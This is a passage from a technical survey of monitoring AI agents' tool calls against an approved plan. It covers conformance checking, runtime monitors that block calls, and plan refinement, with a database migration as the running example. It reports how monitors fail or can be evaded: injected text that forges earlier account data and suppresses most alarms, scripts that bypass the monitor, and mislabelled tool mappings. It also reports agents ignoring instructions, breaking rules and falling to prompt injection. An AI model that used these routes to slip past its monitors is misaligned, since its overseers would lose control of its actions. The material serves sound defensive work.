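Conformance checking compares a trace with a model. Several methods for doing this come from process mining, the analysis of business processes through their event logs. For an agent, the specification serves as the model.

Token replay represents the model as a network in which tokens mark how far the process has got. Each step consumes a token that the previous step produced and produces one for the next. If the token is missing, the program adds one, counts the fault and continues. At the end, it counts any unused tokens as remaining. Carmona, van Dongen and Weidlich (2022), in *Conformance Checking*, give the resulting score, called fitness, as:

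`fitness = ½ (1 − missing / consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining / produced)`

When replayed on the strict migration plan, b s t p e, Runs B and C each have one missing token, because s happens before b, and one remaining token, because nothing uses the token that b produces. Counting the start and end tokens, each replay consumes six tokens and produces six, so both runs have a fitness of 5/6, or 0.83.

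Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen point out in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (2012) that this method typically overestimates fitness, because the added tokens allow too much behaviour. Suppose the agent carries out s t p with no backup, then performs the whole plan correctly. One added token is enough to take the first s, t and p through the network, and the fitness is 0.89. This is higher than for the harmless Run C, even though production changed without a backup.

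### Alignments

An alignment avoids this problem by matching the whole trace to a complete run that the plan permits. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes alignments as the state of the art in conformance checking. An alignment consists of three kinds of move:

- In a **synchronous move**, the trace and the permitted run contain the same step.
- In a **log move**, the trace contains an action that has no match in the permitted run, so the agent added something.
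- In a **model move**, the permitted run contains a step that has no match in the trace, so the agent skipped something.

The tables below align Runs B and C with the strict plan. The sign ≫ means that one side has no matching step.

| Run B | | | | | | |
| :-- | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| Trace | ≫ | s | t | p | b | e |
| Plan | b | s | t | p | ≫ | e |

| Run C | | | | | | |
| :-- | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: | :-: |
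| Trace | ≫ | s | b | t | p | e |
| Plan | b | s | ≫ | t | p | e |

Each alignment has a model move for the backup that should have come first and a log move for the backup that came later.

Many other alignments are possible, including one that treats every action in the trace as added and every planned step as skipped. To find the simplest explanation, van der Aalst and colleagues assign each move a cost, which by default is 0 for a synchronous move and 1 for a log move or model move. The best alignment has the lowest total cost, which is 2 for both runs.

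The cost becomes a fitness score when divided by the cost of the worst case, in which nothing matches. The worst case adds the cost of log moves for the whole trace to the cost of model moves for the cheapest run the plan permits:

`fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost of the worst case)`

The trace and the strict plan have five steps each, so at most 10 steps can be unmatched. Runs B and C each have two unmatched steps, so their fitness is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

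### Finding the cheapest alignment

A plan with branches or repetitions may permit too many runs to compare one by one, so the program searches a graph. Each point combines a position in the trace with a state of the plan's automaton. A log move advances only the trace, a model move advances only the plan, and a synchronous move advances both. The best alignment is the path with the lowest total penalty that reaches a point where the trace has ended and the automaton is in an accepting state.

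For Run C, the search proceeds as follows:

1. The trace begins with s, but the plan requires b, so the two can't match. A model move for b costs 1.
2. The plan now requires s, which matches at no cost.
3. The next action in the trace is b, but the plan requires t. A log move for b brings the cost to 2.
4. The remaining steps, t, p and e, all match.

The search also tries starting with a log move for s, then matching b and adding a model move for s, for the same total of 2. So Run C has two equally good explanations, either that the backup is out of place or that the staging migration is. A program that reports only one of them may mislead the reviewer.

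The best-known search method is A*, which always extends the path with the lowest sum of its penalty so far and an estimate of the penalty still to come. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path that A* selects has the lowest total penalty. Carmona and colleagues warn that finding the best alignment is difficult for an arbitrary model, but an approved plan is usually much smaller than a company's process model. A plan with twelve steps in a fixed order and a run of 300 calls give only about 4,000 points to search, although the number grows quickly if many steps may happen in any order.

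### Separating harmless reordering from dangerous reordering

With equal costs, fitness doesn't distinguish Run B from Run C, and neither does Liu and colleagues' order score. One remedy is to give some moves higher costs. In van der Aalst and colleagues' example, skipping a payment may deserve a much higher cost than skipping a minor check. Another remedy is to align the trace with the loose version of the plan.

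The table compares the two remedies. In the weighted column, moves for b, p and d cost 10 and all others cost 1. Each cell gives the cost of the best alignment, with the fitness in brackets.

| Run | Strict plan, equal costs | Strict plan, weighted costs | Loose version, equal costs |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| A | 0 (1.00) | 0 (1.00) | 0 (1.00) |
| B | 2 (0.80) | 20 (0.57) | 1 (0.83) |
| C | 2 (0.80) | 2 (0.96) | 0 (1.00) |
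| A plus a deletion | 1 (0.91) | 10 (0.82) | 1 (0.86) |

Weights separate Runs B and C because an alignment can match only one of two steps that are in the wrong order. It needs a log move and a model move for the other, so it leaves the step with the lower weight unmatched. In Run C, the staging migration (s) and the backup are swapped, and leaving s unmatched adds only 2 to the total. In Run B, the backup and the production migration are swapped, and both have high weights.

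This works only if the order of the high-cost steps matters. If the engineer also gave the staging migration a cost of 10, Run C would cost 20, the same as Run B. The loose version is more dependable because it directly specifies which steps must precede production. With that version, Run C needs no repair, and Run B needs either a model move for a backup before production or a log move for the production migration.

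Even so, Run B's fitness rises slightly under the loose version, from 0.80 to 0.83, and the run with the deletion scores 0.86. Fitness can also be high over a large set of cases when most of them don't fully match the model. In an example by van der Aalst and colleagues about reimbursement requests, one model fully reproduces only 455 of 1,391 cases but has a fitness of 0.8, because most of the other cases share many steps with it. For a single approved plan, the engineer should check whether the cost is zero and, if it isn't, which steps the agent skipped or added.

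### What a check after the run is good for

Checking a completed run is useful for audits because it can settle questions that stay open while the agent is working, such as whether it ever sent the summary email. Vu and colleagues applied process mining to 371 traces from four agents that ran a simulated coffee shop. The conformance check found that one agent left out the step that calculates the total. Another skipped estimating the preparation time and then remade an item, a step the specified process didn't include.

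The traces came from a workshop in which the researchers deliberately caused some failures, so the traces don't show how often such deviations happen in practice. Eighteen practitioners then explored the results. When asked what was most valuable, 78% chose comparing different paths through the process, and 44% chose compliance. The study measured how useful the practitioners found the analysis but didn't test whether it helped them make better decisions.

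Comparing many runs can also help diagnose a fault in an agent's setup. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a three-agent calculator application 290 times on the same formula. The instructions told the manager agent to delegate and never to call tools itself, but in most runs it called the arithmetic tools anyway. The researchers responded by giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools.

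They also give a rule for the number of runs, n, that such an analysis needs. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a share q of runs, n must satisfy `(1 − q)^n < 0.05`. By this rule, 290 runs are enough to reveal a behaviour that occurs in slightly more than 1% of runs, but a rarer deviation could easily go unseen.

For evaluation, researchers can score many runs against the same specification. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to agents' tool calls for this purpose. Cho and colleagues instead learned automata from the traces. Across twelve datasets, the automata had 7 to 43 states and could replay almost all the behaviour in runs they had not learned from. Features based on these automata helped predict which runs would fail. The best AUROC was 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run ranked as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time.

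A learned automaton describes what agents usually do, which may differ from what a person approved. If agents regularly skipped the backup, skipping it would count as normal. Every state in Cho and colleagues' automata is also accepting, so a run that stopped before sending the email could still have perfect fitness. This method can flag unusual runs for review, but it can't replace a specification based on the plan.

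Even with the right specification, an alignment doesn't show why a step is missing. A model move for b means only that the trace contains no backup at that point. The agent may have skipped the backup, the logger may have failed to record it, or the mapping may have missed it. A reviewer should look at the underlying tool calls before deciding that the agent departed from the plan.

A check after the run also comes too late to prevent harm. In Run B, it would reveal the missing backup only after the production migration had finished. The engineer could then inspect the data and tighten the rules for the next run, but the late backup couldn't restore anything the migration had overwritten.

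## Checking each action before it runs

To stop Run B in time, a program has to compare the production migration with the plan after the agent requests the migration but before the tool runs it. Agent frameworks already allow this. Google's Agent Development Kit, for example, lets developers run their own code before and after every tool call. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) uses these hooks to test rules about the order of calls in a demonstration with three agents. The agents followed the rules in all ten runs with a strong model, but sometimes broke them when a small model replaced it in two of the agents. The paper's checker only raises alerts, but a monitor that runs before each call can also block it.

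### The steps of an online check

An online monitor, meaning one that works during the run, keeps track of the current state of the specification's automaton. For each call, it does the following:

1. Intercept the call before it reaches the tool.
2. Map the tool name and arguments to an action in the specification, such as p for a migration whose target is production.
3. Look up the state the automaton would enter if this action happened, without moving to it yet.
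4. Read the verdict for that state.
5. Allow the call, block it, or ask a person. After a block, tell the agent what was wrong and leave the automaton where it was.
6. For an allowed call, record what happened and move the automaton to its new state.

The trial move in step 3 keeps the trace accurate. If the monitor blocks a production migration, the migration never happens, so it must not count as p.

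The right moment for step 6 depends on the action. As in the mapping described earlier, the automaton registers p when the call starts but b only when the backup succeeds. It can't register t or f until the test results arrive.

If the agent requests an unlisted action with a side effect, the monitor holds the call until the engineer answers.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

The three verdicts described earlier (true, false and inconclusive) leave out whether the run would conform if it stopped now. Runtime verification also has a four-verdict scheme that includes this, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies it to agents.

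| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Permanently satisfied | The trace satisfies the rule, and so does every continuation | `¬p W b` once the backup exists |
| Currently satisfied | The trace satisfies the rule, but some continuation violates it | `G ¬d` while no deletion has happened |
| Currently violated | The trace violates the rule, but some continuation satisfies it | `F e` before the email |
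| Permanently violated | The trace violates the rule, and so does every continuation | `¬p W b` after p without a backup |

The monitor should block a call only if the call would make a violation permanent. If it also blocked calls that left a rule violated but still possible to satisfy, it would stop Run A at the backup, because the agent has not yet sent the email.

The next table applies three rules from the loose specification to an agent that starts as in Run B. After the monitor blocks it, the agent makes the backup but then omits the email.

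| Event | Backup rule | Ban on deletion | Email rule | Response |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| s | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Currently violated | Allow |
| t | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Currently violated | Allow |
| p | Permanently violated | Currently satisfied | Currently violated | Block and ask for a backup |
| b | Permanently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Currently violated | Allow |
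| p | Permanently satisfied | Currently satisfied | Currently violated | Allow |
| The run ends | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated | Report the missing email |

No action can permanently violate the email rule, because the agent could always send the email next. The rule is violated only if the run ends without the email being sent. A monitor should therefore also intercept the agent's announcement that it has finished, so it can alert the agent to a missing email while the agent can still send it.

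### What a monitor can enforce

The backup rule is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Once a run violates a safety property, no later action can undo the violation. The email rule is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, and any unfinished run can still satisfy it. The loose specification combines both kinds, and its ordering rules and ban on deletion are safety properties.

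Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program. The argument rests on three limits of such a monitor:

- It sees only one run, so each run must satisfy or violate the rule by itself. This excludes rules about information flow, because whether a secret influences an output depends on what the output would have been with a different secret.
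- It can't see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. It must therefore reject an unfinished run that violates the rule, even if a later step would have put things right.
- It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Only safety properties fit within all three limits. Under the second limit, a monitor that tried to enforce the email rule would have to halt every run at its first action.

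A time limit can turn a liveness property into a safety property. In Schneider's example, the rule that no user may be denied a resource forever becomes a safety property once it sets a maximum waiting time. Similarly, the engineer could require the email within ten minutes of the production migration. The monitor could then detect a missed deadline, but it couldn't prevent one by blocking calls. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The engineer could make the rule more enforceable by requiring the email to be the next action with a side effect after the migration. The monitor could then block every other such action, although it still couldn't make the agent send the email.

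Schneider's result also explains why enforcing a strict specification is safe but can block harmless runs. A monitor that enforces a strict safety property also enforces every looser property that the strict one implies. If the monitor allows only b s t p e, in that order, no run can break the loose version's ordering rules or its ban on deletion, but the monitor also blocks the harmless Run C. In the extreme case, a monitor that permits nothing enforces every safety property.

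Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, study more powerful monitors that can suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of their own. This lets the monitors enforce some properties that are not safety properties. In the migration example, such a monitor could make the backup itself when the agent requests p too early, or send a standard email if the run ends without one.

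Dropping and inserting actions both need care with agents. An agent chooses its next call after reading the last result, so if a monitor silently drops a call, the agent may proceed as if the call had worked. An inserted action may not be one the engineer agreed to. The engineer approved a backup of the customer table, so the monitor can reasonably make one, but a standard email may not be the summary that the engineer had in mind.

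### ContrAgent: contracts between the agent and its surroundings

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a monitor that can block calls during a run or check a recorded trace afterwards. Its rules are contracts, each with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For the migration plan, the assumption could be that the test tool always reports a pass or a failure, and the guarantee could be that the agent changes production only after a pass. If the tool returns an unreadable result, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a fault by the agent.

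The formulas in a contract refer to simple tests of the run. Some tests check whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an argument matches a pattern. Others compare a number, such as how many times the agent has called a tool, with a limit. A language model can draft the formulas from a written policy, and the system translates them back into words for a person to review.

Each formula corresponds to an automaton that reads which tests are true at each event. ContrAgent keeps only the part of the formula that the agent has yet to satisfy and updates it after each event, which avoids building the whole automaton. The time each check takes therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run. But this method can detect a permanent violation later than a complete automaton would.

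When a call would break a contract, ContrAgent blocks it, redirects it to a safer alternative or refers it to a person. It then tells the agent which contract the call would have broken and, where possible, what to do first. At the end of a session, it lists any unmet obligations, so in the migration example it would remind the agent to send the email before recording a failure.

ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it can miss conflicts between them. In the earlier example, the rules require one email before the production migration and one after it, but allow only one in total. The monitor would allow the first email and the migration, then block the final report. ContrAgent also checks in advance whether any run can satisfy all the contracts together, but a run that never touches production satisfies them all, so this check misses the conflict.

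### Results on four benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, but only SOPBench involved live agents. The last column gives the median and 99th-percentile times for one check, in milliseconds.

| Benchmark | Material | Main result | Time per check |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| SOPBench | Live customer-service tasks with written procedures | Prevented the forbidden outcome in 98% of forbidden tasks, up from 32% with no rules | 0.10 / 0.27 |
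| AgentDojo | Recorded runs with prompt-injection attacks | Cut successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% | 0.16 / 0.93 |
| R-Judge | 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe | F1 score of 91.8% | 0.04 / 0.14 (per record) |
| τ²-bench | 4,464 recorded customer-service runs | Claude 3.7 completed no task four times out of four without a violation | 0.59 / 1.38 |

SOPBench gives the best evidence about enforcement because the agent could respond to a block. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 90% of permitted tasks with ContrAgent and 91% with no rules. Putting the procedures in the prompt prevented 94% of forbidden outcomes, almost as many as ContrAgent did, but the agent then completed only 64% of permitted tasks. Having a second language model judge each call was as safe as ContrAgent, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and a current model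 might handle rules in its prompt better.

When the researchers applied the same contracts to recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the contracts caught 75.1% of the unsafe runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they caught only 54.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test. The researchers attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts didn't cover. False alarms were rare, affecting less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models.

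The AgentDojo result depends on a list of legitimate targets that most monitors wouldn't have. The contracts blocked a risky call if its target came from a tool's output and was not on this list, which came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. An approved plan could supply a similar list if it named the recipients and systems involved. Of the remaining attacks, 82% made no malicious tool call, so no monitor of tool calls could have stopped them.

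On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. Its score fell to zero when breaking a rule also counted as a failure, mainly because of a minor rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the score was between 19% and 59%.

Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and they developed ContrAgent from the company's open-source monitor, so they have an interest in the results.

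### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

ContrAgent waits for a complete call, but a monitor can also intervene while the model is still generating one. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to do this. Its rules use terms such as `Before` and `After`, and the backup rule could look like this:

`Before(migrate(target = x), x == "production", backup(table = y), y == "customers")`

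When the target is production, the rule requires an earlier backup of the customer table. A rule can also check an earlier call's output or query a system's current state. For example, it could check whether the backup still exists, which the trace alone might not show.

Once the model writes a tool name and its arguments, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace. The logic solver Z3 then determines whether any continuation could still satisfy the whole specification. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. Because Z3 considers all the rules together, it should detect the conflict over emails before the production migration, while there is still time to ask the engineer.

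With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the model's output and continue from there. This requires token probabilities that commercial providers don't expose, so with their models Agent-C checks a finished call and prompts again if it fails, much like an ordinary monitor. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, Agent-C used 359 output tokens per invocation and completed 42% of tasks within the rules when it went back, compared with 600 tokens and 37% when it prompted again.

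Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks, and GPT-5 had similar rates. With it, both models followed the policy in every task and completed slightly more tasks correctly. In 17 retail tasks where the user tried to get the agent to break the rules, Agent-C cut Claude's rate of harmful outcomes from 29% to zero.

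The perfect score follows largely from the design, since a call that breaks the specification never reaches a tool. Kamath and colleagues also prove that any run Agent-C marks as safely finished complies with the specification. But Agent-C can't force the model to take an action the specification requires. If the model stops before sending a required email, for example, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error.

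### What a monitor can learn from the trace

Rules that don't refer to a specific plan are less precise. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain type of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. They checked recorded runs against these rules by replaying them through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of GPT-4o's successful attacks but also 29.3% of its harmless runs. The rules also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, which are built from calls that look harmless individually.

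The approval condition had almost no effect, because the recordings contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so the rules flag every action of a risky type. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the rules would perform after a person had approved a plan. In customer-service recordings from another benchmark, τ-bench, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of runs.

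More specific rules gave fewer false alarms. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule with one that flagged only payments to an account that had not appeared in earlier account data. The new rule flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, down from 44%, but it also detected fewer successful attacks, 70% instead of 79%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell across many more runs from other models. An approved plan can be more specific still, because it can name the exact table or account.

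On AgentDojo, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. Either would be early enough for a monitor to block the harmful call. Nobody reran the agents, so the study can't show whether they would have found another way to do the same harm after a block.

The study also found weaknesses in how the monitor interpreted the trace. Its mapping from tool names to types of action matched human labels for 47 of 54 tools. An earlier version treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it also matched unrelated tools with "Slack" in their names. A mistake like this could cause a monitor to count an action as approved when nobody had approved it.

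An attacker can also corrupt the monitor's record of earlier events. The researchers inserted a line of text that made the attacker's account look like an entry in the earlier account data. The monitor then accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. A similar line suppressed 99% of its alarms about emails to outsiders. When the researchers changed the rules so that the monitor relied only on results from lookups the agent had actually made, none of these tricks worked, and detection and false alarm rates stayed the same.

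The same precaution applies to the backup in the migration plan. If the monitor searched all tool output for the words "backup complete", an old log file could satisfy the rule.

### RefineAct: a specification derived from the instruction

A system can also write its own specification for each task. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) describes a system that does this in two stages before the agent starts. A language model first summarizes the user's instruction as a goal with parameters and constraints. A second model call then turns the goal into a series of steps that use the available tools. Both the goal and the steps are written as facts in Prolog, a programming language that answers questions by logical deduction. If a Prolog interpreter finds an error in the code, the model gets up to three further attempts to correct it.

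Each step has a number, an action, parameters, a precondition, a postcondition and an optional constraint. The migration plan might look like this:

```
refined_step(1, backup, [table(customers)],
    true, backup_exists, none).
refined_step(2, migrate, [target(staging)],
    backup_exists, staging_migrated, none).
refined_step(3, run_tests, [target(staging)],
    staging_migrated, tests_passed, none).
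refined_step(4, migrate, [target(production)],
    tests_passed, production_migrated,
    constraint(safety, 'Confirm with user')).
refined_step(5, send_email, [to(team)],
    production_migrated, summary_sent, none).
risky_action(run_sql, 'DELETE', reject).
```

Each step's postcondition is the precondition of the next step. The last line requires the verifier to reject any database command that contains "DELETE".

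During the run, the verifier first looks for risky patterns in each proposed call. It then finds the steps that use the same action and checks whether their preconditions are among the facts already established. This leads to one of four decisions:

| Decision | When it applies | Share of 1,081 actions |
| :-- | :-- | --: |
| Approved | The precondition holds and nothing needs confirmation | 50.7% |
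| Approved with constraints | The precondition holds, but the action needs the user's confirmation | 21.4% |
| Revision required | A precondition is missing, or the agent tries to finish too early | 27.0% |
| Action rejected | The call contains a forbidden pattern | 0.9% |

In Run B, the agent starts with the staging migration. Its precondition, `backup_exists`, is not met, so the verifier requires a revision and suggests running the backup first. This chain is as strict as the numbered list, and it would block Run C in the same way.

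When the verifier requires a revision or rejects an action, it adds an explanation to the agent's working notes and prompts the agent again, up to three times. The agent found an acceptable action in 198 of the 292 cases that required a revision (68%). In most of the other cases, the agent kept trying to finish before completing the remaining steps.

### How much RefineAct's results show

Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools. GPT-4o judged the results. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. Helpfulness may have improved because the verifier's feedback gave the agent its next step and made it less likely to stop early. The average task took 53.8 seconds, up from 33.7.

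| Type of task | Failures without RefineAct | Failures with RefineAct | Successful revisions |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Software development | 88% | 40% | 95% |
| Communication | 77% | 30% | 55% |
| Data management | 61% | 30% | 78% |
| Finance | 74% | 47% | 71% |
| Smart devices | 84% | 48% | 51% |

RefineAct did best on software development, where dangerous commands are easy to recognize by their text. It did worse with smart devices, whose physical state is harder to describe in logic.

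Nobody approves the specification, so if the model makes a mistake in it, the verifier enforces that mistake. One of the paper's examples contains such a mistake. The user asks the agent to transfer $500 to Alice if the balance exceeds $1,000. The goal includes the $1,000 threshold, but the transfer's precondition requires only that the balance be known. The verifier would let the transfer proceed to the confirmation stage with a balance of $600. The Prolog interpreter can't catch this, because it checks only whether the code is well formed. A person who reviewed the steps might notice the missing condition, and those steps could also serve as the plan that the person approves.

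The verifier also seems to match actions to steps too loosely for the migration plan. Batole and colleagues describe matching an action by its name but don't mention comparing its arguments. Once the backup exists, the staging migration in step 2 is ready to run. If the agent then asked to migrate production, the verifier would match the call to step 2 and approve it without the tests or the confirmation required by step 4.

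Another weakness is that when the agent runs out of revision attempts, it carries out its last proposal even though the verifier has not approved it. The exception is an attempt to finish, which ends the run with an explanation of what is missing. An agent that kept proposing an out-of-order production migration would eventually run it. To enforce an approved plan, the system would have to stop or ask the engineer when the attempts run out.

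When an action needs the user's consent, RefineAct inserts a confirmation into the record, including a statement that the user approves that specific call. But the paper describes no step at which a user could refuse, so these entries show where a person should have been asked, not that anyone agreed. They may also have raised the safety scores if GPT-4o treated them as real consent.

The paper identifies the agent's model as GPT-o1, a reasoning model, in its implementation section but as the weaker GPT-4o-mini in its evaluation. Batole and colleagues state that the agents with and without RefineAct used equivalent models. If GPT-o1 ran only with RefineAct, however, the stronger model could account for part of the improvement.

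### What any guarantee depends on

A proof that a monitor blocks every violation holds only if every relevant effect passes through the monitor. For example, a script that changes production directly could bypass the monitor unless only the monitored tool has the production credentials. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the agent's framework reports events faithfully.

The mapping must also be correct, because a monitor that labels a production migration as s will allow Run B even while following the specification.

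The facts behind a verdict must also remain true until the tool acts. The monitor might confirm that the backup exists and allow p, but a cleanup job could then delete the backup before the tool acts. Kamath and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no other process changes the tools' state. That assumption is strong for a company's database, which other programs and people also use. To avoid relying on it, the migration tool could lock the backup against deletion, check that it still exists, and then start.

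Parallel calls cause a similar problem within a single run. If the agent requests the backup and the production migration at the same time, the monitor should hold the migration until the backup has succeeded. Otherwise the migration could start while the backup is still copying the table, or run after the backup has failed.

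## Judging whether a changed or more detailed plan is still the approved one

An agent may change a plan in two ordinary ways after the engineer has approved it. It may fill in details that the plan left out, for instance by expanding "run it on production" into three commands that lock the customer table, run a script and unlock the table. It may also replan when a step fails, for instance by repairing the script after the staging tests fail. In both cases the agent is about to follow a plan that the engineer hasn't read, so the monitor needs a rule for deciding whether the approval still covers it.

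Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a plan is still the approved one. The three commands look quite different from step 3 but may do exactly what the engineer agreed to. Moving the backup three places down the list changes hardly any text, yet it turns Run A into Run B.

### Comparing what two plans permit

A better rule compares the runs that the two plans allow. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, define when a detailed description of a system implements a more abstract one: every externally visible behaviour that the detailed version allows must also be one that the abstract version allows. For plans, let L(P) be the set of traces that the approved plan P permits, and L(N) the set that the new plan N permits. Let α translate the new plan's tool calls into the approved plan's steps and hide any internal ones. Then N is a trace refinement of P when:

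`α(L(N)) ⊆ L(P)`

The same inclusion test applies to whatever enforces a plan. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use it to compare an approved policy with the effects that the resulting credentials and rules allow. In their example, a user lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice, but the mail service receives only a general permission to send mail. The service could check that permission correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

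The theory of communicating processes has long included ways to hide internal steps. Brookes, Hoare and Roscoe use a concealment operator that removes communications between a system's parts from the description and leaves what an outsider can observe. For an agent, the hard part is deciding which steps count as internal. A lookup usually does, but locking the customer table is less clear because customers can't update their details during the lock. The specification should list a short lock as part of the production migration. Otherwise, the default for unlisted side effects applies and the monitor refers the lock to the engineer.

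Refinement is transitive, so if a second revision refines the first and the first refines the approved plan, the second also refines the approved plan. A long series of small edits therefore stays within the approval as long as each version refines the one before it. Requiring each version only to resemble the last would not guarantee this.

*CSP Refinement*, part of a guide to the refinement checker FDR, describes how a program can check refinement automatically for plans with finitely many states. The program starts both plans in their initial states and checks that the approved plan permits every action the new plan could take next. It follows each action in both plans, repeats the test on the resulting pair of states, and stops when it finds no new pairs. Suppose the agent proposes s t p e, with no backup. The loose version's automaton rejects p after s t, so the program can return s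 t p as a counterexample, which the agent can use to fix its plan.

A new plan that passes this check stays within the rules, but the agent may still have made a bad choice. The migration plan doesn't name the tests, so an agent could pick a single test that only confirms the database starts, and its plan would still refine the approved one. If the choice of tests matters, the engineer has to set a minimum in the specification.

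### One planned step, three commands

A refinement mapping is a function that assigns a state of the approved plan to each state of the detailed one. For step 3, the mapping can ignore the lock and look only at the production data:

| Command | Detailed state afterwards | State in the approved plan | Step in the approved plan |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| (start) | Unlocked, old data structure | Production unchanged | |
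| Lock the table | Locked, old data structure | Production unchanged | None |
| Run the script | Locked, new data structure | Production changed | p |
| Unlock the table | Unlocked, new data structure | Production changed | None |

Each command must correspond either to a step that the approved plan permits at that point or to no change at all. Repeating a state is called stuttering. Abadi and Lamport consider only specifications that treat a behaviour the same with or without such repeats, so the lock and unlock commands don't affect the comparison. The mapping also makes the proof easier, because the checker can examine one command at a time instead of reasoning about whole runs.

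Sometimes no mapping exists even though the detailed version is a correct refinement. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two systems that each display ten arbitrary values. One chooses all ten before displaying any, and the other chooses each value as it displays it. An observer can't tell them apart, but no function can derive the first system's stored values from the second system's state, because the second system hasn't chosen them yet. The remedy is a prophecy variable, which is extra state that fixes a future choice early without affecting visible behaviour. A history variable restores information about the past that the detailed version has discarded. If the abstract version needs more internal steps between visible changes than the detailed one, the proof has to add stuttering steps. Abadi and Lamport prove that these additions always make a mapping possible under three technical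 conditions.

An agent's plan is usually small enough that a monitor can compare the sets of traces directly. The monitor shouldn't reject a revision just because a program failed to find a mapping.

### Plans that do nothing

*CSP Refinement* points out that, under trace refinement, a process that never performs any action refines every process. This well-known weakness arises because trace refinement normally counts unfinished runs as traces, since a run may have to be judged before it ends. The empty trace is then a trace of every plan, so if the agent replaced the rest of the migration with "stop here", the new plan would pass.

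One fix is to add completion obligations, which define the traces that count as finished, such as those in which the agent has sent the email. Every finished trace of the new plan must also be a finished trace of the approved plan, and the new plan must be able to finish from any point it can reach. The plan "Stop here" fails the second condition unless the work is already done.

A more detailed plan may also need rules that the approved plan lacks. If the agent locks the customer table and then abandons the script, customers are shut out. The approved plan doesn't include a lock, so the mapping omits it, and checking the approved plan's rules won't catch the problem. The detailed plan should therefore include the rule `G(lock → F unlock)`, which requires every lock to be followed eventually by an unlock.

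Failures refinement is another repair. A failure is a pair (t, X), where t is a trace and X is a set of actions that the process may refuse after t. The new plan passes if all its traces and failures are also traces and failures of the approved plan. Suppose the approved plan lets the agent choose whether to begin with the backup (b) or the staging migration (s). At the start, the agent may refuse either action if it is ready to do the other, but it may not refuse both. A plan that begins with s passes this test, while a plan that does nothing fails it because it refuses both actions.

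Even this version can miss a process that performs hidden actions forever, such as an agent that endlessly looks things up, since the mapping hides lookups. CSP has a stronger form of refinement that also compares these endless internal loops, called divergences, but for an agent it is simpler to limit the number of lookups or the length of the run. Mestel and Roscoe (2019), in *Translating between models of concurrency*, show how to turn refinement questions in several richer models, including one based on failures, into tests of trace inclusion, which a program that can only compare traces can run.

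### Trace validation in distributed software

Software engineers already use mappings and stuttering on production systems, but to find bugs rather than to authorize actions. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) compares a program's logs with a specification in TLA+, a language that describes systems as state machines. A model checker searches for a run of the specification that matches the log. A logged event that changes nothing in the specification counts as stuttering. If one event combines two of the specification's steps, engineers can join those steps for the comparison.

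The method found mismatches in every program the researchers tried, but some of the specifications were wrong. One did not allow a computer to send an ordinary message to itself, although the program did. Similarly, when an agent's revised plan does not match a specification, the specification may be too strict.

In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) applied trace validation to the software behind one of Microsoft's ledger services. Together with model checking and ordinary tests, it helped the team find six serious bugs before they affected customers. Existing tests had already triggered one of these bugs, but their checks were too weak to detect it. Adding the logging took about a day. Getting most of the logs to match the specification took about two engineer-months, partly because someone had to work out whether each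 mismatch came from the program or the specification. A second, simpler specification took about a week.

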